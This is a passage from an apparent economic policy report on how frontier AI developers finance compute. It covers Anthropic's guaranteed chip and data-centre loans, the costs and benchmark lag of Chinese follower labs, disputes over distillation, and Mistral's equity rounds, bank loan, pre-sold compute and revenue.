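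The other $15.2 billion paid for data centres at five sites, with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. At each site, a developer sets up a project company that borrows the money, builds the data centre and leases it to Fluidstack, a cloud company. Fluidstack provides the capacity to Anthropic and pays rent to the project company, which repays its lenders. Here the guarantor is Google, which covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

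At one of the sites, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf raised $3.2 billion at 7.75%. Fluidstack signed a ten-year lease for each building, starting when TeraWulf delivers it. If Fluidstack misses its rent, Google can either pay the rent and take over the lease or make a single payment toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf. Google's guarantee starts only when each lease does. Until then, lenders rely on TeraWulf to finish the building, which probably helps explain the high interest rate.

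If the chips fill all five sites, the two sets of loans come to about $35 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's general estimate of $38 billion. Lenders have thus financed most of a system that Anthropic couldn't have bought with its 2025 revenue.

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to hold back the leading developers in the near future. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. Anthropic's case strongly supports Epoch AI's conclusion, because lenders arranged much of the money in early 2026, before its revenue jumped, and some lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee. But they made these loans during a boom, to a company that had just grown tenfold in a year. Repaying $34.5 billion in five equal yearly payments at 6% interest would take $8.2 billion a year, nearly all the revenue Anthropic had when it announced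 the plan. Lenders would be unlikely to accept payments that large relative to revenue from a company that was growing more slowly.

### Could Europe borrow in the same way?

A growth fund would have to buy a lot of shares to provide as much financing as a lease and a guarantee can support. The loans for Anthropic's chips and buildings are worth about €43 billion, more than eight times the target of the Scaleup Europe Fund, and they didn't dilute any shareholder's stake. Equity still has to come first, because a developer needs it to build a model that customers will pay for, and without those customers it can't credibly promise five years of rent. But once a company has growing revenue, another €300 million of equity may be worth less to it than a customer's long contract or a guarantor that lenders trust.

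Mistral already uses some debt and long contracts. A European public bank could add a loan guarantee. Suppose a developer leases €3 billion of chips through a separate company, and the bank guarantees €2.6 billion of the loans that paid for them. If the developer fails and the chips sell for €1 billion, the bank pays €1.6 billion. With a 10% chance of failure, the expected cost is €160 million, about half the largest single investment EQT plans to make.

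The average understates the risk because a developer is most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak, which is also when used chips will be cheap. Broadcom can accept this risk because it earns money on each sale and might place the racks with another customer, but a public bank has neither advantage. The bank would also have to charge the developer what a private guarantor would, or it would fail the market investor test and part of the guarantee would be state aid.

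Governments can also be customers, as they will be in the gigafactory programme. A long public contract for AI services would help a developer lease chips, but it would need to be firm, because lenders can't rely on a general preference for European suppliers.

### What happens if growth slows

Anthropic had committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases by early November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That total excludes a further $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The payments stretch over as much as two decades, but the $895.4 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

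Anthropic's customers have promised much less, because they mostly pay for what they use and many can leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in June the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It now offers lower prices to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. Price cuts and discounts had already cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

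If revenue stopped growing at the level of the third quarter, Anthropic would have $68 billion in annual revenue and owe $70 billion a year for compute alone. If prices then fell by a fifth and customers used no more, revenue would fall by $13.6 billion. Anthropic could survive this for some time, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit in September, and the listing brought in $117.6 billion more. But these come to less than a third of its commitments, so over the longer term it depends on growth.

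Some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, while its chip leases run for five. If it needs less capacity in 2032, it can let the chip leases expire, but it will still have to pay for the power or find another buyer for it.

A guarantee moves the risk of default to the guarantor, and here the same few companies hold much of that risk in several forms. Broadcom sells chips to serve Anthropic, guarantees the loans that pay for them, offers Anthropic credit and owns its shares. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose on all four. Google is in a similar position. The large technology companies also have less cash to spare than they used to. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, draw on savings or sell shares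 to keep investing at the same rate.

A crisis among the American developers could make chips and data centres much cheaper for a European developer to rent. But lenders would also become more cautious, and private investors might stop funding AI altogether. A European developer could benefit only if it already had cash, long contracts or a government willing to fund it when nobody else would.

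## Whether a follower can stay close for far less

A follower may not have to match Anthropic's spending, which makes every European sum look tiny. Chinese developers have released models nearly as good as the best American ones months after those came out, on budgets Europe could afford. If a European company could do the same, a few billion euros might be enough.

### What MiniMax and Z.ai spent

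Denain and Wu took research spending at MiniMax and Z.ai from the companies' prospectuses, which don't include the cost of each model. They estimated those costs by applying their formula to the number of operations that went into each model. They then compared each year's spending with the models released in the 12-month period that began one quarter later, because developers pay for a model some months before they release it. The chips' efficiency and hourly price are uncertain, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values.

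| | OpenAI, 2024 | MiniMax, Oct 2024–Sept 2025 | Z.ai, July 2024–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Experiments and other research | $4.5 billion | $109 million | $189 million |

A follower that skips experiments by reading the leaders' papers or studying their models should spend a larger share of its research money on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share hardly differs from OpenAI's.

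MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which accounted for about 40% of the company's training compute and could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to about 12%. That is probably too low, because the calculation removes the cost of training those models but keeps the cost of the research behind them. So even MiniMax's share is weak evidence that followers save on experiments.

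In total, neither Chinese company spent even 5% of what OpenAI had spent on research compute in 2024. But a government that budgeted only for the final training run would still be badly short of money.

### How many months behind

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one score. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, according to Epoch AI. The table gives some scores, with estimates of training compute where they exist.

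| Model | Developer | Released | Score | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | 153.5 | No estimate |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | 151.6 | No estimate |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | 158.2 | No estimate |

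Kimi K2.5 was released less than six months after GPT-5 and scored nearly as high, using about an eleventh of the training compute. At the prices in Denain and Wu's example, its final run would have cost about $13 million. The estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative and the scores have wide error bars, but these uncertainties are unlikely to explain such a large gap in compute. This is good evidence for Bruegel's view that followers can catch up cheaply.

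The four-month average may understate how far behind the followers are, though. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other. Gemini 3 Pro had beaten Kimi K2.6's score five months before Kimi K2.6 came out.

The more recent figures in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* are also less favourable. In October 2025, open-weight models lagged closed ones by about three months on average. In October 2026, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. On a test of reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture, the lag was about seven months. These tests are narrow, so they don't prove that the overall gap has grown since May.

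Developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from the companies that hosted the open models for the private tests, some of which may have run them in a degraded form. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to any single figure for the gap because it hides which abilities open models have and which they lack.

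Moonshot's Kimi K3 surprised many people in July 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among those who had expected a Chinese model to need at least six more months to approach the best American ones. Overall, the best followers are probably four to eight months behind, and closest on the kinds of task that public benchmarks cover.

### Where Mistral stands

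Mistral is further behind the frontier than the Chinese developers are. Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, scored 39 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Mistral's best result up to then, according to LabIndex's *Mistral Medium 3.5*. In mid-June, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. The April and June scores may come from slightly different versions of the index, but the 12-point gap between Mistral and Z.ai is too large for that to matter much. Z.ai had reached the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 3.4 months.

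Mistral Large 4 followed in October. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* lists it at 26 on a new and much harder version of the index, which emphasises long professional tasks such as fixing software or analysing documents. Medium 3.5 scores only 5 on the same version, so Mistral improved a great deal in about five months. The leading American models still score far higher.

Mistral describes Large 4 as state of the art among open-weight models in cybersecurity, finance and manufacturing. Ten days after Mistral introduced it, Epoch AI's cybersecurity ranking still listed GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model. However, Mistral had not yet published Large 4's parameters, and Epoch may not have tested it.

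Mistral therefore hasn't shown that it can do what Moonshot and Z.ai have done. It trails both companies, and public money would have to help it catch up with them before it could hope to stay four to eight months behind the frontier.

### Copying ideas and copying answers

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them by inventing better methods than theirs, copying their methods or learning from their models.

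Invention is the least promising way for a follower to stay close to the leaders at lower cost, because most new ideas need large experiments and the leaders can run more of them. The leaders also pay more, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek.

Copying methods works better. When OpenAI released o1, the first model that reasoned at length before answering, several other developers produced similar models within months, some with several times less training compute. But leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need about three months to train a model with it, which alone accounts for much of the lag on Epoch's index.

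The third way is distillation. The developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves money because the stronger model's owner has already paid for the trial and error that led to good answers.

DeepSeek tested this publicly by distilling its reasoning model R1 into smaller models made by Alibaba. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of a hundred or more on a mathematics benchmark, but only severalfold on GPQA. Epoch AI guesses that it saves several times the compute across a broad range of abilities, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. A follower that wants its model to reason well on unfamiliar tasks must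 still do its own reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error.

### The disputes over distillation

In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It said MiniMax alone had extracted more than 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that these exchanges could have yielded about 100 billion tokens (pieces of words), whereas about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. The evidence against Z.ai is much weaker. The research company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu point out that a model could learn to do this from AI-written text on the web.

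Nobody outside these companies knows how much of their progress came from distillation. If a large part did, European governments should be careful about using Chinese budgets to estimate what a European follower would need.

Mistral could hardly copy Claude on that scale. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, and Mistral would be easier to sue than a company in Beijing or Shanghai. A lawsuit over where its models came from would also be unwelcome to the banks and governments that buy from Mistral. The American developers can also withhold their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

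Distillation also conflicts with the security argument for a European champion. If the developer relied on American models for its training data, losing access to them would halt its progress just when Europe needed it.

Chinese open-weight models are safer to learn from. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 without restrictions on its use, so Mistral could download it and nobody could withdraw it afterwards. But a developer that learned mainly from Kimi would trail Moonshot, which itself trails the frontier. Moonshot has also since attached conditions to Kimi K3.

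### Following is getting more expensive

The budgets in the Chinese prospectuses are already out of date. MiniMax's research costs in the first half of 2026 were 2.5 times its revenue, according to 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). On revenue of $117 million, that comes to about $290 million, nearly as much as the $314 million MiniMax spent on everything, including staff and serving customers, in the first nine months of 2025.

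A strong European follower with a tenth of OpenAI's research compute would need roughly $2.5 billion in 2026, or €2.2 billion at $1.16 to the euro. This assumes that half of OpenAI's roughly $50 billion of compute for the year goes to research, as in 2025. Mistral's €3 billion round would pay for about 17 months of the follower's compute, if Mistral spent it on nothing else. But OpenAI's compute spending triples each year, so staying at a tenth would take about €6.5 billion in 2027.

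MiniMax and Z.ai managed with much less than a tenth in 2025, and a European company might too. But Chinese investors seem to think the cheap phase is over. Leading developers such as Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, according to 鞭牛士's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), which summarises a report by the research firm Rhodium Group. The 2026 sum is about €23 billion, more than four times the target of the Scaleup Europe Fund. State funds and related institutions supplied about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, so most of the money was private.

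### Can a follower pay its own way?

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. The breakdown below, from 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, shows recent annualized revenue.

| Company | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
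| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | About $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | About $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The comparison is rough. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains that when customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba include some cloud computing and related business, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026). Rhodium estimates DeepSeek's revenue at only $500 million, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026).

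Still, some followers are growing fast. Z.ai's annualized revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. A company that spends a tenth of what the leaders spend could sustain itself on a tenth of their revenue if it kept the same share of each sale.

Followers keep a much smaller share of their revenue than Anthropic does after paying the direct cost of serving customers. 鞭牛士 puts this share, the gross margin, at about 65% for Anthropic, 45% for DeepSeek, 26% for Z.ai and 18% for MiniMax. A developer with Anthropic's margin would need $3.8 billion in revenue to pay for $2.5 billion of research compute out of sales. With Z.ai's margin, it would need $9.6 billion, nearly as much as all six Chinese companies earn together.

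### Competing with your own free model

Margins are low partly because any cloud company can download an open-weight model and sell access to it without paying the developer. On 26 August 2026, Z.ai published the parameters of GLM-5.3 Flash and began selling the model at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can choose between hosts. 张 reports that 12 other companies were offering it a day later, and 26 by 15 September. Eight of the 26 were cheaper than Z.ai, whose share of the model's use on OpenRouter had fallen from 88% to 22%. Use of the model grew by 17% over those 20 days, but Z.ai's daily volume fell by 70%. Across all platforms, DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

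A survey by Menlo Ventures, an American investor in Anthropic, found that open models' share of the tokens companies use rose from 11% to 19%, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4% (cited in 李, 2026, *中国大模型，不想只卖API了*). This implies that the price companies paid per token for open models fell from about half the price of closed ones to less than a fifth. American companies spent 89% of their open-model budgets on Chinese models, which leaves at most 11% for Mistral and everyone else.

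Chinese developers are trying to get some of this money back. The licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models, and earn more than $20 million a year, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot reportedly wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from the model. The licence may be hard to enforce, because American copyright normally protects only human work and it isn't clear that a model's parameters qualify. Several developers have also raised their prices. Z.ai did so three times in 2026, and demand kept growing. But *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Chinese developers had cut some prices by as much as 99% within six months, so prices haven't settled.

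Mistral faces the same pressure because it publishes most of its best models. It has no clear cost advantage either. Its Large 4 model costs $2.06 per task on the Artificial Analysis index. 虎嗅网 reports Rhodium's figures as $0.04–0.50 per standard task for most leading Chinese models and $2–4 for the strongest versions of Claude. The tasks may differ, but if they are at all similar, Mistral's customers pay nearly American prices for a weaker model.

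Some of them will do so because they want a European supplier, and those customers usually want a model installed on their own systems. Z.ai earned 73.7% of its revenue from such projects in 2025, at a gross margin of about 49%. It cut that share to 13.5% in the first half of 2026 because each project needed its own installation and maintenance, and costs did not fall much as the business grew. Mistral may therefore earn better margins than Z.ai does now, but from a business that is harder to expand.

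### If AI speeds up the leaders' research

Everything so far assumes that the leaders advance at roughly the same pace as before. They could speed up, because AI now does part of their research and they can run more copies of better models than followers can. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers would pay, has recently been doubling about every month. This measures usage rather than research speed, but OpenAI probably would not devote so much scarce compute to the agents if they did not help.

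Suppose the leaders gain one point a month on Epoch's index, about the pace from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and a follower is six months, or six points, behind. If AI doubles the leaders' pace but not the follower's, then after a year the leaders will have gained 24 points and the follower 12. The follower will then be 18 points behind, which is nine months of progress at the leaders' new pace, and the gap will keep widening by a point a month unless the follower speeds up too.

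A European follower could benefit from buying many of the same coding agents and continuing to copy what the leaders discover. But OpenAI's researchers can use a new model before anyone else can buy it, and OpenAI pays only for the compute an agent runs on, while a competitor also pays OpenAI's profit margin. If progress were faster, the follower would also fall further behind during the three months it takes to train a copy.

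## How Mistral is financed

Europe has backed Mistral both as a champion and through a growth investor. France treats it as a champion. A public bank owns shares in the company and lends to it, and public bodies buy from it. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which is meant to choose companies for their expected return, chose Mistral for the fund's third investment. But most of Mistral's money comes from manufacturers, American funds, commercial banks and customers who have ordered computing capacity that Mistral still has to build.

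### Five rounds in three years

Mistral has raised about €5.8 billion since it started in 2023. Sacra describes Mistral's first two rounds, and Asia Business Daily's *'European OpenAI' Raises 900 Billion Won... Samsung and Nvidia Also Invest* covers the third.

| Round | Amount | Post-money valuation | Lead investor | Public investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, June 2023 | €105 million | About €240 million | Lightspeed (US) | Bpifrance |
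| Series A, December 2023 | €385 million | About €2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz (US) | Unclear |
| Series B, June 2024 | €600 million | €5.8 billion | General Catalyst (US) | Bpifrance, Belfius |
| Series C, September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | ASML (Netherlands) | Bpifrance |
| Series D, September 2026 | €3 billion | More than €21 billion | Samsung (South Korea), with the Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG Equity (US) as co-leads | Scaleup Europe Fund, Bpifrance, Luxembourg, Belfius |

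American venture funds led Mistral's first three funding rounds. Manufacturers led the last two, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. These were ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Samsung, which makes the chips. Mistral was therefore able to raise money despite Europe's shortage of large growth funds, but it had to find companies with a business reason to invest.

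### Whose money it was

ASML supplied €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion Series C and became Mistral's largest shareholder, with about 11%. At least three-quarters of the round was therefore European, and nearly all of the European money was private.

The Series D is much harder to divide because Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* names 23 investors but gives no amounts. Nine are in the EU and nine are American. The other five are Samsung and four venture firms that are British or work on several continents.

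Samsung has not disclosed how much it invested or what stake it received. *삼성, ‘유럽의 오픈AI’에 베팅…미스트랄 4.7조 투자판 주도* (Kwon, 2026) cites July press reports of an investment of up to €1 billion. The Scaleup Europe Fund's initial investments are normally at most €300 million. If both invested these maximums, they supplied 43% of the round, and the other 21 investors supplied the remaining €1.7 billion.

The European Commission would provide a fifth of the €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund, so its share of a €300 million investment by the fund would be €60 million, or 2% of Mistral's €3 billion round. Bpifrance, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and Belfius, a bank that the Belgian state took over in 2011, invested unknown amounts. Unless one of them invested an unusually large sum, public money was a minor part of the round.

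Mistral could probably have raised the money without the European fund. On 21 July, two weeks before the fund legally existed, Dastin's *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* cited a Bloomberg report that Mistral was in talks to raise about €3 billion at a valuation of €20 billion. The final round was the same size, at a slightly higher valuation. However, EQT, the fund's chosen manager since May, may already have been part of the earlier talks.

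The fund may be more useful to Mistral in other ways. Lepke, Braun and colleagues, who work for EQT, promise introductions to customers and access to EQT's large data-centre business. Mistral needs this help now that it builds its own data centres.

### What €3 billion bought

If all of the €3 billion paid for new shares, Mistral was worth about €18 billion before the round, and investors in the round bought a little over 14% of the company, according to FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026). The article also notes that the headline valuation rose by about 80% in a year, but existing shares gained only about 54%, because part of the higher valuation is the new cash. It adds that Mistral hasn't said whether earlier shareholders sold some of their shares in the round. If they did, the company received less than €3 billion.

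An early public investor in Mistral would have had to spend heavily to keep its share. A government that owned 5% after the Series B, a stake worth €290 million, would have needed to invest another €85 million in the Series C and €150 million in the Series D to stay at 5%. If it had invested nothing more, it would now own about 3.7%, worth roughly €770 million. That would be an excellent return for a growth fund, but a government that wanted influence over a champion would have lost about a quarter of its share in just over two years.

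Mistral can't match Anthropic by selling shares. Its entire value of €21 billion, or $24.4 billion at $1.16 to the euro, would cover little more than seven months of Anthropic's compute spending at the rate of the third quarter of 2026.

### The loan for 13,800 chips

In March 2026, Mistral borrowed $830 million from seven banks to equip a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips. The French company Eclairion built the site, according to *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros* (Laurent, 2026).

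Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks, calls Mistral's loan Europe's first "limited recourse" financing of AI chips. In this kind of loan, lenders expect repayment mainly from one project's income and equipment, and have only a limited claim on the rest of the borrower's business. They must therefore judge whether the chips will earn enough to repay the loan. The banks' willingness to lend on these terms is good news for other European developers, who have few assets apart from their chips.

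Two of the seven lenders, Bpifrance and La Banque Postale, belong to the French public sector. The others were BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole, HSBC, Natixis and the Japanese bank MUFG. Mistral hasn't published the interest rate. If the rate is 7% and Mistral repays the loan in five equal yearly payments, each payment will be about $202 million. That is half of Mistral's annualized revenue in February and a fifth of the $1 billion it expects to reach by the end of the year.

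The chips are enough for large training runs. Each GB300 can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, two and a half times as many as the chips in Denain and Wu's example. At 25% of peak speed, as in that example, all 13,800 could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in about 13 days, or a run as large as the one estimated for GPT-5 in about three months. The site's computing power is between that of a medium and a large EU gigafactory at opening. The banks and Mistral reached that capacity about two years before the first gigafactory is likely to open.

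Mistral's plans were larger at first. In June 2025, The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* reported that the site would have 18,000 Nvidia chips. The March loan may cover only some of the chips Mistral intends to install there.

### Selling capacity before it exists

In August 2026 Mistral introduced European Compute Units, which let customers reserve computing capacity years in advance. The first buyers were ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the IT company Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they have committed for about five years and can't leave early.

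A buyer commits money now and receives computing time once Mistral has built the capacity. The buyer can use that time for any Mistral Compute service as its needs change, according to Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). The announcement doesn't give the amount each buyer has committed or pays in advance.

Such a promise helps Mistral borrow even without an advance payment. Suppose a group of customers promises €200 million a year for five years, and running the chips costs €50 million a year. The remaining €150 million a year can repay a loan of about €615 million at 7% interest. The customers bear part of the risk because they are still tied to the contract if Mistral builds late or the price of computing falls.

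Microsoft has made the largest known commitment. In July it agreed to use part of Mistral's European capacity, in what Microsoft and Mistral (2026) call a "multibillion dollar commitment". Mistral will install thousands of chips from Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin generation. Microsoft gets more capacity for its cloud in Europe, and it also offers Mistral's models to its customers. It already owned shares in Mistral but bought none in this deal, and it did not take part in the September round.

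If Microsoft's commitment were worth $2 billion over five years, it would bring in $400 million a year, as much as Mistral's annualized revenue at the start of 2026. Lenders also have much less reason to worry about Microsoft's ability to pay than about Mistral's. In that respect, the contract resembles Google's guarantees for Anthropic's data centres.

The deal fits less well with independence from America. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) notes that Mistral's supplier of critical chips is still American, and that one of its main customers now is too. If Washington ordered Microsoft to stop serving Europeans, Mistral would keep the chips but lose much of the income meant to pay for them.

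### From 44 megawatts to a gigawatt

The loan brought Mistral's capacity to 44 megawatts. Some of its computing is on sites that were not built for it. According to *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe* (Alsop, 2026), another company, Digital Realty, hosts a 10-megawatt cluster for Mistral at its own campus south of Paris. Mistral has also announced a €1.2 billion investment in Sweden. It aims for 200 megawatts of capacity by the end of 2027 and up to one gigawatt by 2030.

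One gigawatt is about half the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt costs $38 billion, or around €33 billion. That is eleven times the September round and one and a half times Mistral's valuation. Even if lenders covered 80% of the cost, Mistral and its partners would still have to find €6.6 billion.

Lenders provided roughly $50 billion for Anthropic's data centres, more than five times Anthropic's revenue at the time, which gives some idea of what they will accept. At a similar ratio, $1 billion in revenue would let Mistral borrow around $5.5 billion, enough for about 145 megawatts. That would nearly get it to its 2027 target. Reaching a gigawatt would take either far more revenue or many more customers like Microsoft, whose contracts lenders would trust whatever happened to the rest of Mistral's business.

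Mistral must also compete for companies to build its data centres. Fluidstack, a cloud company that provides computing capacity to Anthropic, was to help set up Mistral's site at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Laurent cites a Bloomberg report that Fluidstack has since withdrawn from another large French project to concentrate on the US.

### Revenue

Mistral's annualized revenue was about $20 million at the beginning of 2025. A year later it was "north of $400m", Mensch told the Financial Times, as Sharecast News (2026) reported in February. Figures for later dates are forecasts.

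In September, Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, said the company was on track for $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026, according to Landauro and Howcroft in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. Mensch told CNBC that he expected to beat that figure if current trends continued. Annual recurring revenue is what customers would pay over a year if their continuing contracts stayed unchanged, so a company can reach $1 billion in December after earning far less than that during the year.

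Mistral's earlier targets blurred this difference. In January, Mensch said the company should "cross a billion by the end of the year", which a report reposted by Climateer Investing (2026) presented as more than €1 billion of revenue in 2026. In May, VentureBeat also reported a target of €1 billion in revenue for the year. If monthly revenue rises steadily from its February level to the level promised for December, revenue for 2026 will total about $635 million, or €550 million. In that case, either Mensch was talking about the annual rate, or Mistral will fall well short of its original target while still growing very fast.

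With $1 billion in annual revenue, Mistral would be about as large as Moonshot or DeepSeek. The September investors valued Mistral at about 24 times that expected revenue. Anthropic was worth nearly $1.5 trillion when it listed, about 23 times the annualized revenue it already had. By this rough measure, investors didn't value Mistral less for being European. Its funding rounds are small by American standards mainly because its revenue is also small.

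Mistral earns money by running its models for customers, selling tools for adapting them and sending engineers to install them. It has more than 125 large customers, including Airbus, HSBC and several public bodies. Most customers run Mistral's models in their own data centres or cloud accounts, so they don't yet need the computing capacity that Mistral wants to build. Mistral is betting that many of them will want it to host the models.

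### Investors who are also customers

Several organisations deal with Mistral in more than one role.

| Organisation | Owns shares | Lends | Buys from Mistral | Sells to Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Yes | | Models and computing capacity | |
| Samsung | Yes | | Models for chip design and production | Possibly memory chips later |
| Microsoft | Yes | | Computing capacity | |
| Nvidia | Yes | | | Chips |
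| BNP Paribas | Yes | Yes | Models and computing capacity | |
| HSBC | | Yes | Models | |
| French public bodies | Bpifrance | Bpifrance, La Banque Postale | Caisse des Dépôts, the defence ministry | |

An order from a shareholder is weaker evidence of demand than an order from an unrelated customer, because the shareholder also gains if Mistral's value rises. Suppose a company owns 10% of Mistral and orders €50 million of services a year. If investors value Mistral at 24 times its revenue, the order adds €1.2 billion to Mistral's value. The shareholder's stake rises by €120 million on paper, more than it spends on the order in two years. Nobody has shown that ASML or Samsung buys for this reason, but the incentive exists. Stanciuc makes the same point about ASML's compute units and notes that neither side has hidden the connection.

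Caisse des Dépôts has a different motive. Its chief executive, Olivier Sichel, called innovation without foreign suppliers "an imperative for Europe" when he backed the compute units. A public body that wants Mistral to succeed may order capacity that a private company would not. Such orders are one way to support a champion, but they don't prove to a growth investor that there is commercial demand for the product.

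Some of these relationships are evidence of the product's quality. BNP Paribas became Mistral's first customer in 2023, and a customer that has used a product for years knows more about it than most investors do. Samsung plans to use the models in its own chip operations, where a bad model would cost it money. Microsoft committed billions without receiving any new shares, so its order is the best evidence of demand for Mistral's computing capacity, although chips are so scarce that Microsoft might have rented them from almost anyone.

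### Research lab or data-centre operator?

Mistral says its data centres support its research. Lepke and colleagues describe a cycle in which open models attract cautious customers, Mistral's engineers turn trials into lasting contracts, and the experience improves the next models. Owning the chips makes this cycle cheaper and lets Mistral train at cost rather than pay a cloud company's profit margin. Long customer contracts let it borrow for larger sites than it could afford alone.

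Mensch says the September round is meant to pay for training. "We have built Mistral to train models and to scale them," he told the Financial Times, according to The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* (2026). He expects the money to give Mistral about as much compute as the Chinese developers have. This is plausible, because the leading Chinese companies together raised about €23 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If eight companies had shared that equally, each would have received about €2.9 billion, slightly less than Mistral's €3 billion.

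Others think Mistral is becoming a different kind of company. FW.MEDIA writes that a research lab hires scientists and rents chips, whereas an infrastructure company must find land and electricity, keep thousands of chips running and replace them before they are too old. The French commentary *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI* argues that Mistral has gone from a direct rival of OpenAI to a specialist in European digital sovereignty because it lacked the computing power and funding to keep up.

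Mistral's decision in August to host Z.ai's GLM-5.2 strengthened that impression. Hosting another company's open model brings in revenue without any research costs. Such hosting has cut into Z.ai's own sales. Mensch defended the decision as giving customers a choice while keeping their data in the region they want. European customers do get a stronger model on chips that a European company runs. But Mistral has less need to train the best open model itself if it can earn money from one that another company trained.

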